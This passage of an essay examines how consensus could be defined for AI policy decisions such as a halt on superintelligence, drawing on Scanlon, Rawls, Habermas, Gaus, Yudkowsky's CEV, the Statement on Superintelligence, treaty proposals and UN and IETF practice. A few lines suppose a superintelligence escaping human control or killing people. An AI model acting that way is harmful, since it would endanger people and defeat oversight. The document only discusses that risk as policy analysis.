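A government that could have funded research but did nothing would be going against near-universal agreement. But the halt has no agreed place in the ranking. By Korinek and Balwit's definition, an AI system violates social alignment only if it contradicts a comparison on which society generally agrees, so imposing a halt would not violate it. This definition seems too lenient, because an option can satisfy it just by being controversial. A halt is clearly one of the cases where Korinek and Balwit say governments must find a way to resolve the conflict, rather than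 one where society may agree to leave people free to choose.

Near-universal agreement also weakens when we link comparisons. If 95 per cent of people prefer A to B and 95 per cent prefer B to C, as many as 10 per cent may disagree with one step or the other, so we can be sure only that 90 per cent prefer A to C. That doesn't meet a 95 per cent standard. After ten steps, we can be sure only that half prefer the first option to the last. Complete unanimity doesn't have this problem, but it would leave far more options unranked.

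Korinek and Balwit add that larger groups generally agree on less. If agreement must be unanimous, adding people can remove agreed comparisons but never create new ones. Under a 95 per cent rule, adding people can also create agreement. If 94 of 100 people prefer audits to nothing, support is too low, but if another 100 people join and all prefer audits, it rises to 97 per cent and meets the threshold. So even a partial ranking depends on whose preferences count.

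Sen also showed how to rank some options when people disagree. In his example, the emperor Nero supposedly benefited from the Great Fire of Rome because it let him expand his palace. We can't measure exactly how Nero's pleasure compared with the suffering of the thousands who died, but his pleasure would need an absurdly large weight for the fire to have been a good thing.

This idea can be made more precise. Suppose an intervention helps G people and harms L people by amounts that look similar, and we are sure only that no person's gain or loss matters more than k times as much as anyone else's. The intervention then certainly does more good than harm if

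G > k × L.

If 99 per cent of people gain and 1 per cent lose, this holds for any k below 99. If 60 per cent gain and 40 per cent lose, k must be below 1.5, and we probably can't be sure that it is. The earlier intervention that killed 1 per cent of people and made the rest slightly richer would not pass under Sen's method, because a death matters far more than 99 times as much as a small rise in income. But the method is a way of judging benefit, so people may still not agree to an intervention that passes.

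### Agreement for incompatible reasons

Even unanimous agreement can be misleading. Imagine that two rival blocs, East and West, are considering a treaty to pause AI development for five years. Exactly one of them will be ahead when the pause ends. Compared with no treaty, coming out ahead is worth 10 units to a bloc, and falling behind costs it 20. Each is 80 per cent sure that it will come out ahead, so each expects to gain

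0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 units.

Both sign, but one will gain 10 and the other will lose 20, so together they are certain to lose 10. They agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong.

The French philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*, meaning agreement on an action that is based on conflicting beliefs and aims. In 2004, the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler discussed a similar case, in which two men agree to a duel because each is confident of winning. They proposed that a group must respect its members' unanimous preference only when the members agree on the relevant probabilities. They proved that, given some standard assumptions about rational choice, the group should then take a weighted sum of its members' values and separately average their beliefs. If East and West have equal weight, the average belief gives each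 an even chance of coming out ahead. Under that belief, each has an expected loss of 5 units, so the group should reject the treaty.

This condition may be too strict for AI policy, because people disagree so much about the chance of catastrophe that hardly any agreement would qualify. In 2014, Gilboa and Schmeidler, with Larry Samuelson, suggested a milder test for such cases, which requires that there be some single belief under which everyone would gain. The treaty fails this test because East and West would each need at least a two-thirds chance of coming out ahead to avoid an expected loss, and under any single belief their chances must add up to one.

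Now suppose the pause also reduces the risk of extinction, and that this is worth 15 units to each bloc. Coming out ahead is then worth 25 units, and falling behind means losing only 5. Both blocs expect to gain if East's chance of coming out ahead is anywhere between one-sixth and five-sixths. Their agreement therefore no longer depends on incompatible hopes about who will come out ahead, though they may still have them.

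Voters can also reach spurious agreement. Ann wants faster AI progress and supports a pause because she thinks companies will stockpile chips and leap ahead when it ends. Ben wants AI development to stop and supports the same pause because he thinks it will become permanent. A poll would count both as supporters, although they want opposite outcomes. At least one of them will probably regret supporting the pause once they see how it turns out.

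Such agreement is very weak evidence that an intervention benefits everyone. It counts for more as consent, because adults and governments are entitled to take risks that others think foolish, and nobody deceived East or West. But consent is more convincing if people know what they are agreeing to. Before they sign, a mediator could tell each bloc that the other is also 80 per cent sure of coming out ahead. If both still want the treaty, we have more reason to respect their choice. If one withdraws, it would probably have left the treaty anyway when it began to fall behind.

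People with different beliefs can also agree without any such confusion. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did so when they asked for the ability to slow AI research down, which someone can want even if they doubt it will be needed.

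## Can a consensus be defined by what people would accept under better conditions?

The mediator improved the conditions under which East and West decided by telling each bloc how confident the other was. Several philosophers go much further and look for *idealised agreement*, meaning what people would accept if they were better informed, more reflective or more reasonable. People often disagree out of ignorance or spite, or because they want a better deal, so idealising them might remove many of their objections.

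Each version of the idea removes different objections. The versions are easier to compare when applied to the same intervention, such as the ten-year halt on superintelligence from the earlier example. The halt raised a healthy adult's chance of being alive in thirty years from 90 to 96 per cent, but lowered a patient's from 45 per cent to zero.

### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out one version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Roughly, he holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. The people he imagines know the relevant facts, are under no pressure and want to find principles that others with the same aim could accept. But they keep their own interests. We can apply his test in four steps:

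1. Take a principle, such as "governments may halt a technology to reduce a risk of mass death".
2. Find the strongest objection that any one person could make to it, based on what it would do to someone in their position.
3. Find the strongest such objection to each alternative.
4. If some alternative would leave everyone with a weaker objection than that one, the person can reasonably reject the principle.

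Bob objects to any AI that leaves heretics unpunished. He loses his veto under this test because his complaint isn't about anything that happens to him. A holdout who only wants more money also loses his veto, but anyone who would bear a serious burden can still object.

However, Scanlon doesn't let us add up different people's objections. The halt lowers the patient's chances by 45 percentage points, while the race lowers each healthy adult's by six. If we measure objections by these losses, the patient's is much stronger, and the objections of a billion healthy adults can't outweigh it. The test could then forbid a halt that benefits nearly everyone.

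Philosophers who accept Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to measure objections this way. If we look at how things turn out instead, someone killed by AI loses as much as someone killed by the disease. The two deaths also differ morally, because developers would impose the risk from AI on other people, whereas nobody gave the patient the disease. Many people think a complaint about being killed is stronger than one about not being saved. So the test doesn't clearly allow or forbid the halt, but it does give governments a good reason to look for a version of the halt that exempts medical research, since that would weaken the patient's objection.

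Much also depends on the word "reasonably". Somebody has to judge how strong each objection is, and critics say this requires already knowing what is right.

### The same principle for different reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that free people would go on disagreeing about religion and how to live, however well they reasoned. Gabriel explains that Rawls therefore asked them to agree only on principles for a limited subject, which each person could accept for their own religious or philosophical reasons. Rawls called this an *overlapping consensus*.

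In an overlapping consensus, people continue to endorse a principle after they have seen it in practice, whereas the spurious agreement between Ann and Ben would probably end once they saw the pause's effects. Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough.

A plausible candidate is the principle that nobody may expose everyone else to a serious risk of death without their agreement. A Catholic could accept it because life is sacred, a utilitarian because mass death is terrible, and a follower of Kant because it is wrong to use people merely as a means. But they could all accept the principle and still disagree about the halt, because they might disagree about whether the risk from superintelligence is serious. They might find it easier to agree on a rule that a halt begins if tests reveal certain dangerous abilities.

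Rawls idealises the group more than its members, by counting only *reasonable* doctrines. Followers of these doctrines regard other people as free and equal and will cooperate with them on fair terms. If Bob would use a powerful AI to punish people for their beliefs, the consensus excludes him without changing his mind.

This resembles the trick in an earlier example, where dismissing opponents of a halt as unreasonable raised support for the halt from 80 to 94 per cent. But Rawls's criterion concerns how people treat others, not what they think of a particular policy. Someone who opposes the halt but would accept losing a fair vote is reasonable in his sense.

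### Gabriel's three routes

Gabriel thinks the main task in choosing principles for AI is to find ones that people with different beliefs can accept as fair, not to discover the true moral theory. Even if someone discovered that theory, they probably couldn't convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who weren't convinced. He suggests three ways to find fair principles, which are to look for an overlapping consensus, to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own position, and to combine people's actual views by a fair method.

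For the first route, Gabriel considers *human rights*, which have supporters in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions who defend them for different reasons. Nearly everyone seems to agree that people deserve some protection from violence. But Gabriel points out that widely supported negative rights, such as the right not to be attacked, give little guidance about what to do. Positive rights, such as a right to health care, give more guidance but have much less support.

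The halt brings these two kinds of right into conflict, because it protects people from being killed by AI but delays treatment that could save the patient. Since the negative right has wider support, human rights seem to favour the halt if the danger is great enough. Human rights are a good candidate for an overlapping consensus about what nobody may do to others, but they are a poor guide to how much risk justifies a halt, because no declaration of rights specifies whether a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent risk is too high.

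More specific statements about AI don't do much to establish a consensus. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles: transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. The review also found that interpretations of these principles differed widely. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of an overlapping consensus on AI.

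The second route is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*. People choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so they can't favour themselves. Gabriel expects they would want AI to be safe and would probably want opportunities for human control. They might also oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose.

Behind the veil, nobody knows whether they are the healthy adult or the patient. Suppose a share f of people are patients. Someone with an equal chance of being anyone has a better chance of survival with the halt if

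0.96 × (1 − f) > 0.90 × (1 − f) + 0.45 × f,

which is true if fewer than about 12 per cent of people are patients. But someone who cares most about the worst position they might occupy would choose the race, because it gives the patient a 45 per cent chance instead of none.

So people behind the veil would reach opposite answers depending on how they treat risk. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) describes the same split in the theory of justice. The economist John Harsanyi showed that people who had an equal chance of being anyone and maximised their expected welfare would choose utilitarianism. Rawls thought people behind the veil would give priority to the least advantaged. But he designed his principles for a society's basic institutions, so he might not have applied them to a choice between survival chances.

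Nobody can really forget who they are, either. Neuman summarises critics who say that asking people to ignore their race may also mean asking them to ignore what they know about racism. He suggests that a language model could approach impartiality by drawing on the views of many kinds of people instead of asking people to set them aside. But he warns that a model may seem wise only because it was trained to sound moderate, and that one balanced answer can hide several incompatible views.

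Gabriel's third route is *social choice*, which combines people's actual views. Methods that do this automatically are limited by Arrow's theorem and the inconsistency of people's preferences. Gabriel also considers voting and public discussion, which can make a decision legitimate as well as justified. Even if people behind the veil of ignorance would choose a halt, that doesn't mean anyone has authorised a government to impose one.

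### Idealising the conversation

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas idealises the discussion between people. According to the discourse principle in his *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. Anyone may take part and question any claim. People speak honestly and without threats, so only the quality of their reasons matters.

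A holdout can't just refuse until someone pays him, because an objection needs a reason. But anyone with a reason that the others can't answer can still object. The patient clearly has such a reason. Bob can also explain his religious reasons, and a better discussion might not change his mind.

A halt that two governments negotiated in secret would not meet Habermas's standard, even if it turned out well. Neither would a company's private decision to launch a superintelligence. To meet the standard, a worldwide discussion would have to include farmers in Niger as well as engineers in California, and the companies would have to reveal their safety test results.

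No real discussion can last long enough for everyone to agree. Habermas accepts majority votes when people must decide, as long as the losers can reopen the argument later. This seems to favour a temporary halt over a launch, since people can lift a halt but may be unable to undo a launch. But the patient's death during the halt is also permanent, so delay isn't a neutral way to keep the discussion open.

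### A veto for everyone in an idealised public

Gerald Gaus, an American philosopher, let each person veto a moral rule, a power that Rawls and Scanlon restrict. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), he argued that nobody has authority to impose a moral rule on others unless each of them has sufficient reason to accept it. To test a rule, he imagined people who reason competently from the values that real people hold. They aren't perfectly informed, and they may accept a rule for different reasons. The rule fails if any of them would rather have no rule on the subject.

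The table shows how three members of this public might rank a ten-year halt, a two-year halt and compulsory licences for AI developers.

| Member | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Worried parent | Ten-year halt, two-year halt, licences, no rule |
| Patient | Licences, two-year halt, no rule, ten-year halt |
| Believer in free enterprise | Licences, no rule, two-year halt, ten-year halt |

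Only licences are acceptable to all three, because each of them prefers licences to no rule. The patient vetoes the ten-year halt, and the believer in free enterprise vetoes both halts. If he came to prefer the two-year halt to no rule, it would be acceptable too. Gaus didn't think philosophy could then show which of the two was better, and left the choice to the gradual process by which societies settle on shared rules.

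Gaus's approach removes holdouts because the members of his public rank the rules sincerely. But principled objections remain, and the person who likes rules least has the most power. The result also depends on the default, as it did for Barry's railway passengers. If developers may build superintelligence only with everyone's acceptance, the parent can veto a launch, just as the patient vetoed the ten-year halt.

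### Coherent extrapolated volition

Gaus idealises ordinary people only slightly, but CEV idealises them much more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. It is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't really help him.

Yudkowsky proposes that an AI should *extrapolate* people's wishes by working out what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. For example, Fred may want to kill Steve out of hatred, but also believe that hatred is never a good reason to kill and hope to become less hateful. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the murder, then his extrapolated wishes don't include it.

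Extrapolation can go wrong in different ways, for which Yudkowsky provisionally introduces three measures:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. Fred's future wishes may depend on choices he hasn't made yet.
- *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other. Someone is muddled if they would reject a banana when they had one and complain when they didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person today. At a short distance they would readily agree, at a medium distance they would need a long education first, and at a long distance they would find it incomprehensible.

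*Coherence* is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. CEV therefore gives nobody an absolute veto. Yudkowsky defends letting a large majority overrule individuals in some cases. For example, an AI that extrapolated a baby's wishes in isolation might not find any wish to become an ordinary adult, but nearly everyone else would want the baby to become one.

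In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, the AI leaves people alone where their wishes don't cohere. For instance, it would stop a machine from killing everyone but wouldn't choose people's pizza toppings.

### Why preventing something takes less agreement

Yudkowsky originally wanted CEV to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity has a thousand possible futures, preventing one leaves 999 open, while steering humanity into one rules out the other 999. Wrongly steering humanity into a future is therefore likely to do much more harm than wrongly preventing one.

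The same applies when an AI is unsure what people would want. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. He would give more weight to a distant self's warnings than to its instructions.

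Before he finished the document, he decided that these rules might not belong in the initial design. If every change required wide agreement, people might be unable to replace bad rules with better ones. He still thought these rules could be part of a good world that people later chose to live in.

A ten-year halt would rule out every future in which superintelligence arrives in that time, including those in which it saves the patient. Stopping one reckless launch would rule out far fewer futures, and a permanent ban would rule out far more. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, the halt should therefore require more agreement than stopping the launch but less than the ban, even though all three only prevent something.

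Using CEV to decide on a halt is also impractical, because the extrapolation would need an extremely advanced AI. People can't build a superintelligence to find out whether they should build one. They can only guess what it would conclude, and Yudkowsky warns against giving such guesses much authority. He says humans usually shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, no politician should claim to be following that person's real wishes. The same applies to a campaigner who says humanity would support a halt if it thought about the matter properly.

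### Agreeing on a method before seeing the result

One purpose of CEV is to help people agree on a method even if they disagree about what the AI should do. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would let the other program a preferred figure into an AI, but both might let the AI work out the mass from the evidence.

The comparison also shows a weakness. Each scientist may accept the method because they are confident that it will prove them right. Yudkowsky gives a more extreme example, in which unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers include all humanity in the extrapolation because they expect everyone to come to accept Islam. Yudkowsky expects a quite different result, so their agreement with him would resemble the treaty between East and West, which both blocs signed because each expected to come out ahead.

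The scientists could still regard the result as fair, because both think evidence should decide the question. People who disagree about values may share no such standard, and the losing side may reject the method as soon as they see the answer.

### How fanatics could win in a parliament

CEV also needs a way to handle disagreements that survive extrapolation. One suggestion is a parliament in which delegates bargain on behalf of everyone's extrapolated wishes. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed a similar parliament to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and vote, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Delegates who hold 10 per cent of the seats therefore have something to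 bargain with, whereas under majority rule the others could ignore them.

Cederborg's *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* shows what might happen if the delegates represented all humans. Suppose 1 per cent of people are fanatics who sincerely want everyone else to suffer as much as possible. If negotiations fail, the delegates must expect a lottery in which the fanatics have a 1 per cent chance of deciding everything. The other delegates will therefore make large concessions to avoid the lottery.

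The table shows how large, assuming that everyone else's benefits are proportional to their share of resources, from 0 for getting nothing to 1 unit for the best outcome.

| How bad the fanatics' favourite outcome is for everyone else | Value of the lottery to everyone else | What the fanatics could demand |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 0.89 | About 11% of resources |
| 100 units | −0.01 | All resources |
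| 1,000 units | −9.01 | All resources, and a punishment of up to 9 units |

In Cederborg's example, the fanatics would rather guarantee a lesser punishment than take a small chance on the greatest one. The others also vote for the lesser punishment, because the gamble is even worse for them. The lesser punishment could still be horrific, as long as a clever AI could think of something far worse.

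In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this objection is more than enough reason not to use a lottery over who becomes dictator as the starting point for bargaining. But the lottery was meant to protect minorities. Cederborg points out that without it, a solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Some readers responded that such fanatics are very rare or would change their minds on reflection, which would reduce the danger. But it would still be reckless to build a superintelligence that is safe only if no one remains a determined sadist after the extrapolation.

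Cederborg's remedy is to give each person special influence over preferences about that person. In one version, the AI would count a preference about Steve only if it expressed concern for his well-being or if he approved. The fanatics would then have nothing to threaten him with, though someone would still have to define what counts as a preference about Steve.

Governments bargaining over a real halt face a milder version of this problem. A state that threatens to build superintelligence recklessly can demand more for agreeing to stop. Better-informed delegates wouldn't solve this, because the threat may be sincere.

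### Would reflection make people agree?

All these approaches would work better if reflection led people towards the same values. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them. People with different values may agree today because they all need things like health and wealth, but once they have plenty of both, they may want to use them very differently. If there is no objective moral truth, people who start with different values and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. Even if there is one, some people may not look for it, or may find it and not care.

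MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful that people with different values could make deals that give each of them much of what they want, but they recognise that threats could ruin such deals, as in Cederborg's parliament.

Their doubts matter less for a halt than for CEV. Their doubts are about whether humanity would achieve something close to the best possible future, which requires agreement on a great deal. A halt needs much less agreement about values, as Yudkowsky and Soares argued, so reflection would mainly need to bring people's estimates of the danger closer together.

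Joel Leibo of Google DeepMind and his co-authors reject the search for convergence more completely. In a 2025 paper that compares social progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, they criticise what they call the *axiom of rational convergence*. This is the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics if they could talk long enough under ideal conditions. Leibo and his co-authors think lasting disagreement is normal and societies should manage it. They want AI systems to follow the norms of the setting they are in, communities to adapt the systems to their own needs, and many overlapping authorities to share control and revise the rules over time.

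History gives this view some support. Catholics and Protestants in Europe largely stopped killing each other without settling their theological differences. Managing disagreement also doesn't require anyone to guess what people would think under better conditions.

But it works best when communities can live by different rules. A school and a comedy club can use chatbots with different standards of politeness, but a superintelligence built in one country could kill people in every other country. Managing disagreement about a halt would probably mean a treaty that rival states tolerate for different reasons and renegotiate regularly. Such a treaty might be easier to get than an overlapping consensus, but it would reflect the power of the states that negotiated it. People with little power, such as the landless farmer in the earlier example, might therefore gain little protection.

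### The dilemma of idealisation

If we idealise people only a little, many of their objections remain, but if we idealise them a lot, any agreement they reach no longer belongs to actual people.

Unanimity would take a lot of idealisation. In the earlier example of 8,300 people like Bob, reflection that worked 99.9 per cent of the time still left about eight objectors. For a 50 per cent chance that nobody objects, it must work more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A process that almost nobody can resist starts to look more like replacing people than informing them. Rawls avoids changing Bob's mind by leaving him out, but then Bob hasn't agreed either.

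The best defence is that ordinary consent already involves some idealisation. If a surgeon lies about the risks of an operation, the patient's signature doesn't count for much, and we ask what she would have decided if she had known the truth. We don't think this replaces her with another person. Fred's case is similar, because he wants the diamond and would thank anyone who told him which box it was in.

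So we could limit ourselves to corrections that people would accept by their own standards, then check the result by giving them the information and asking them. This bases the agreement on what real people say, though it doesn't produce unanimity. We could also treat imagined objections and imagined approval differently, as Yudkowsky suggested for distant selves. If we expect that people would object to a policy once they understood it, that is a good reason to wait and ask them, but we still need to ask if we expect them to approve.

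This defence works less well for superintelligence than for Fred, because nobody can check the facts by opening a box. Suppose a woman thinks life after a successful launch would be worth 1.5 times as much as life without superintelligence. By the earlier formula, she should favour a launch if the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.5 is more than 1, but oppose it if the risk is 50 per cent. Anyone who claims to know what she would want if fully informed must first decide what the risk is, and will probably use their own estimate.

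It would be more honest to ask what she would accept if she knew how widely experts' estimates differ and why. This is a modest idealisation, because someone could explain the disagreement to her in an afternoon. If she still opposed the halt, its supporters could say she was mistaken, but not that she secretly agreed with them.

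## What working definitions of consensus are in use, and how do they perform?

Organisations that need agreement can't wait for people to become better informed or more reasonable, so they use rougher definitions of consensus. The best-known one in AI safety comes from the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control.

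*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories of the Statement who agree on little else. They include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and several evangelical leaders. About 68,000 people had signed by late 2025, according to *From Slaves to Synths* (2026). That is about one in 122,000 of the people alive, so the Statement isn't a consensus of humanity. It is more interesting as a proposal for when a ban should end.

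### When do scientists agree?

The signatories didn't specify what share of scientists makes a broad consensus or who counts as a scientist. Climate research shows how much such choices can matter. In 2013, John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 papers on climate change. Of those that took a position on whether humans cause global warming, 97 per cent said they do. But two-thirds took no position, so only 33 per cent of all the abstracts endorsed the claim. Most of the researchers who took no position probably thought the claim too obvious to repeat, whereas an AI researcher who says nothing about superintelligence may never have thought about it.

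A headcount can also hide a serious minority view. Suppose 90 per cent of experts think a launch has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, and the other 10 per cent think the chance is 50 per cent. Nine in ten experts agree that the risk is low, but the average estimate is 5.9 per cent.

The first condition also requires scientists to agree that developers *will* build superintelligence safely, not just that they could. A researcher might be sure that a safety method works but doubt that a company racing its competitors would take the time to use it. She would then be judging companies and governments, which she may know no more about than anyone else.

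### Who would certify it?

Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, would leave the decision to independent experts with no money at stake, as with new medicines. In a debate published as Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he also says that before a company can start building a nuclear reactor, it must show that it expects less than one meltdown in 10,000 years. Engineers can base such estimates on long experience with pumps and valves, but nobody has any experience with superintelligence, so the experts would have to rely much more on theory and on tests of weaker systems.

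The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could report that scientists agree, but it couldn't recommend lifting a ban. The panel says its mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement without prescribing policy. The United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026) introduced Bengio, who signed the Statement, as one of the panel's two leaders. Opponents of the ban might distrust him if the panel reported that superintelligence was still too dangerous, but his signature would make the opposite finding more convincing.

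*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) argues for giving a similar role to NeurIPS, a large annual conference of AI researchers, and draws lessons from the UN's climate panel. A conference can consult many more specialists than a panel of 40, but many of them work for AI companies, and Tegmark would exclude those who do.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts whose approval would be needed to relax a treaty's limits on AI. Governments could ask the council one of two questions:

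- *How likely is a catastrophe if the limits end?* This is what people most want to know, but a government that was more willing to take risks, or more worried about unemployment, might reject the council's answer.
- *Have researchers solved a list of specified problems?* This is easier to check, but solving them all might not make superintelligence safe, and companies would have a reason to satisfy the wording of the list and ignore its purpose.

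Finke found no exit criteria to copy in earlier treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. He therefore suggests a five-year treaty, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments couldn't agree on the conditions in that time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

Finke's treaty seems to reverse the Statement's default. The signatories want the ban to continue until people agree that it should end, whereas the treaty would end unless governments agreed to continue it. A small group of stubborn scientists could therefore prolong the Statement's ban, while a stubborn government could end Finke's treaty.

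### What is strong public buy-in?

The second condition is even less precise. It could mean a worldwide poll, a referendum in each country or a vote in each parliament, and the signatories didn't say how large a majority they had in mind.

People who work out the details of a ban tend not to include public approval among the conditions for lifting it. Finke compares seven kinds of condition, and none of them is public approval. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at MIRI, describes how the Statement's ban might work in practice, and its possible conditions don't include public approval either. It would put a council in charge of the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. If both countries held referendums before lifting the ban and just over half of their people approved, only about 11 per cent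 of humanity would have said yes, because about 21 per cent lives in those two countries.

Companies could also try to create public support. Zvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, remembers people there saying they needed to "sell the public on AGI" so that the public would let them build it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything humans can. A poll taken after a billion-dollar advertising campaign would be weak evidence that people had accepted the risk. The views of randomly chosen citizens who had heard from both companies and critics would be better evidence, though somebody would have to choose the critics.

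A reader of Zvi's blog asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Genetic engineering came fairly close. In 1974, leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions. When Harvard planned a new laboratory for such work in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a panel of local residents to study them. In 1977, the panel recommended allowing the experiments with extra safeguards, and the council agreed.

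So scientists and the public can both approve a frightening technology within a few years. But the public in this case was one city, and the scientists could start with small experiments in sealed rooms. A superintelligence would be much harder to test that way.

### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who helped to write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the Statement's conditions would make a ban dangerous. His argument in the debate with Tegmark goes roughly as follows:

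1. A law would have to define superintelligence, and a plausible definition might also cover useful systems, such as an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics but threatened nobody.
2. Researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them in a confined setting.
3. The ban would therefore need an exemption for some approved group.
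4. This group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world, perhaps as part of a global cartel of governments.

Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply said that nobody should ever build a superintelligence. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed they added the conditions as a compromise for people like Ball.

Some of Ball's critics replied that a statement of aims needn't include a policy. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that people can make it widely known that they care about something before they work out what to do. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. That is true, but it doesn't show that those campaigners should have waited for a definition.

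Tegmark also thinks a law could avoid defining superintelligence by listing unacceptable harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and requiring companies to show that a powerful system wouldn't cause them. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the Statement, likewise describes it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense. This answers Ball's first step fairly well, but he replied that a regulator enforcing such a law would soon have to consider other harms, such as job losses, and that established businesses would use the regulator to block competition.

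The second step is harder to answer. Another critic said developers can prove a technology safe before building it. Zvi, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone could prove a superintelligence safe and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, but that would still require evidence that the risk is low.

A partial solution, based on Finke's treaty, is for governments to limit the computing power that developers can use to train an AI, then raise the limit in small steps. Researchers could study each slightly stronger system before anyone built the next, and no single group would need a monopoly. This works only if danger increases gradually. If one small step produced a system that could escape human control, the experts would learn too late that it was unsafe.

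### How UN climate talks overruled Bolivia

Governments have negotiated about climate change for over thirty years without agreeing on what consensus means. They have never adopted the voting rule in their draft rules of procedure because they couldn't agree on when to vote, so they decide almost everything by consensus. In UN practice, consensus usually means that nobody formally objects.

At climate talks in Cancún in December 2010, almost every country supported a package of agreements. Bolivia objected that the promised cuts in emissions were much too small and would allow disastrous warming. The chair, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus didn't give one country a veto. She noted Bolivia's objection and declared the agreements adopted.

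A year earlier in Copenhagen, about half a dozen countries, including Bolivia, had objected to a similar deal, and the conference only "took note" of it. If both conferences had been applying a single rule, it would have let six objectors block a consensus, but not one objector in 194. But nobody had agreed on a threshold, and the mood of the meeting and the skill of the chair probably mattered more than the number of objectors.

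Who objects also matters. In 2012, the chair of the talks in Doha ignored an objection from Russia. The following June, Russia and two allies protested by blocking the agenda of one of the main negotiating groups for a whole two-week session. Bolivia had little power to retaliate. If the United States or China were the only country to object to a treaty on AI, a chair would gain little by overruling it, because the treaty couldn't work without that country.

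Bolivia also had a point, because a UN report published shortly before the Cancún meeting had found that countries' pledges fell well short of what was needed to keep warming below two degrees. The other countries could still reasonably prefer a weak agreement to none. Espinosa had to let Bolivia speak, but nobody had to show that its objection was mistaken.

### Rough consensus among engineers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, takes objections more seriously. It has no formal membership and tries to avoid votes. Its working groups look for *rough consensus*. Pete Resnick explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) that a group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated them all.

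In practice, the chair of a working group does something like this:

1. She asks whether anyone can't live with the proposal, rather than how many people like it.
2. Anyone who objects must give a technical reason.
3. The group considers the reason and either changes the proposal or explains why it won't.
4. If the chair thinks the group has properly answered every objection, she declares rough consensus, even if some people still disagree.
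5. Anyone who thinks she was wrong can appeal.

At meetings, the chair may ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The humming gives her a rough idea of opinion, but she isn't supposed to treat the louder side as the winner. Resnick says that a proposal with 100 supporters and five opponents may lack rough consensus, for instance if the five have found a flaw nobody has addressed. A proposal with five supporters and 100 opponents might have it, if the 100 are only repeating an objection the group has already answered.

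This rule would handle several of the earlier examples well. A holdout who only wants money could give no reason for objecting. For the patient who opposes a ten-year halt, the group could exempt medical research or explain why that would be too dangerous. Bolivia would have been entitled to an explanation of why the weak pledges were better than the alternatives.

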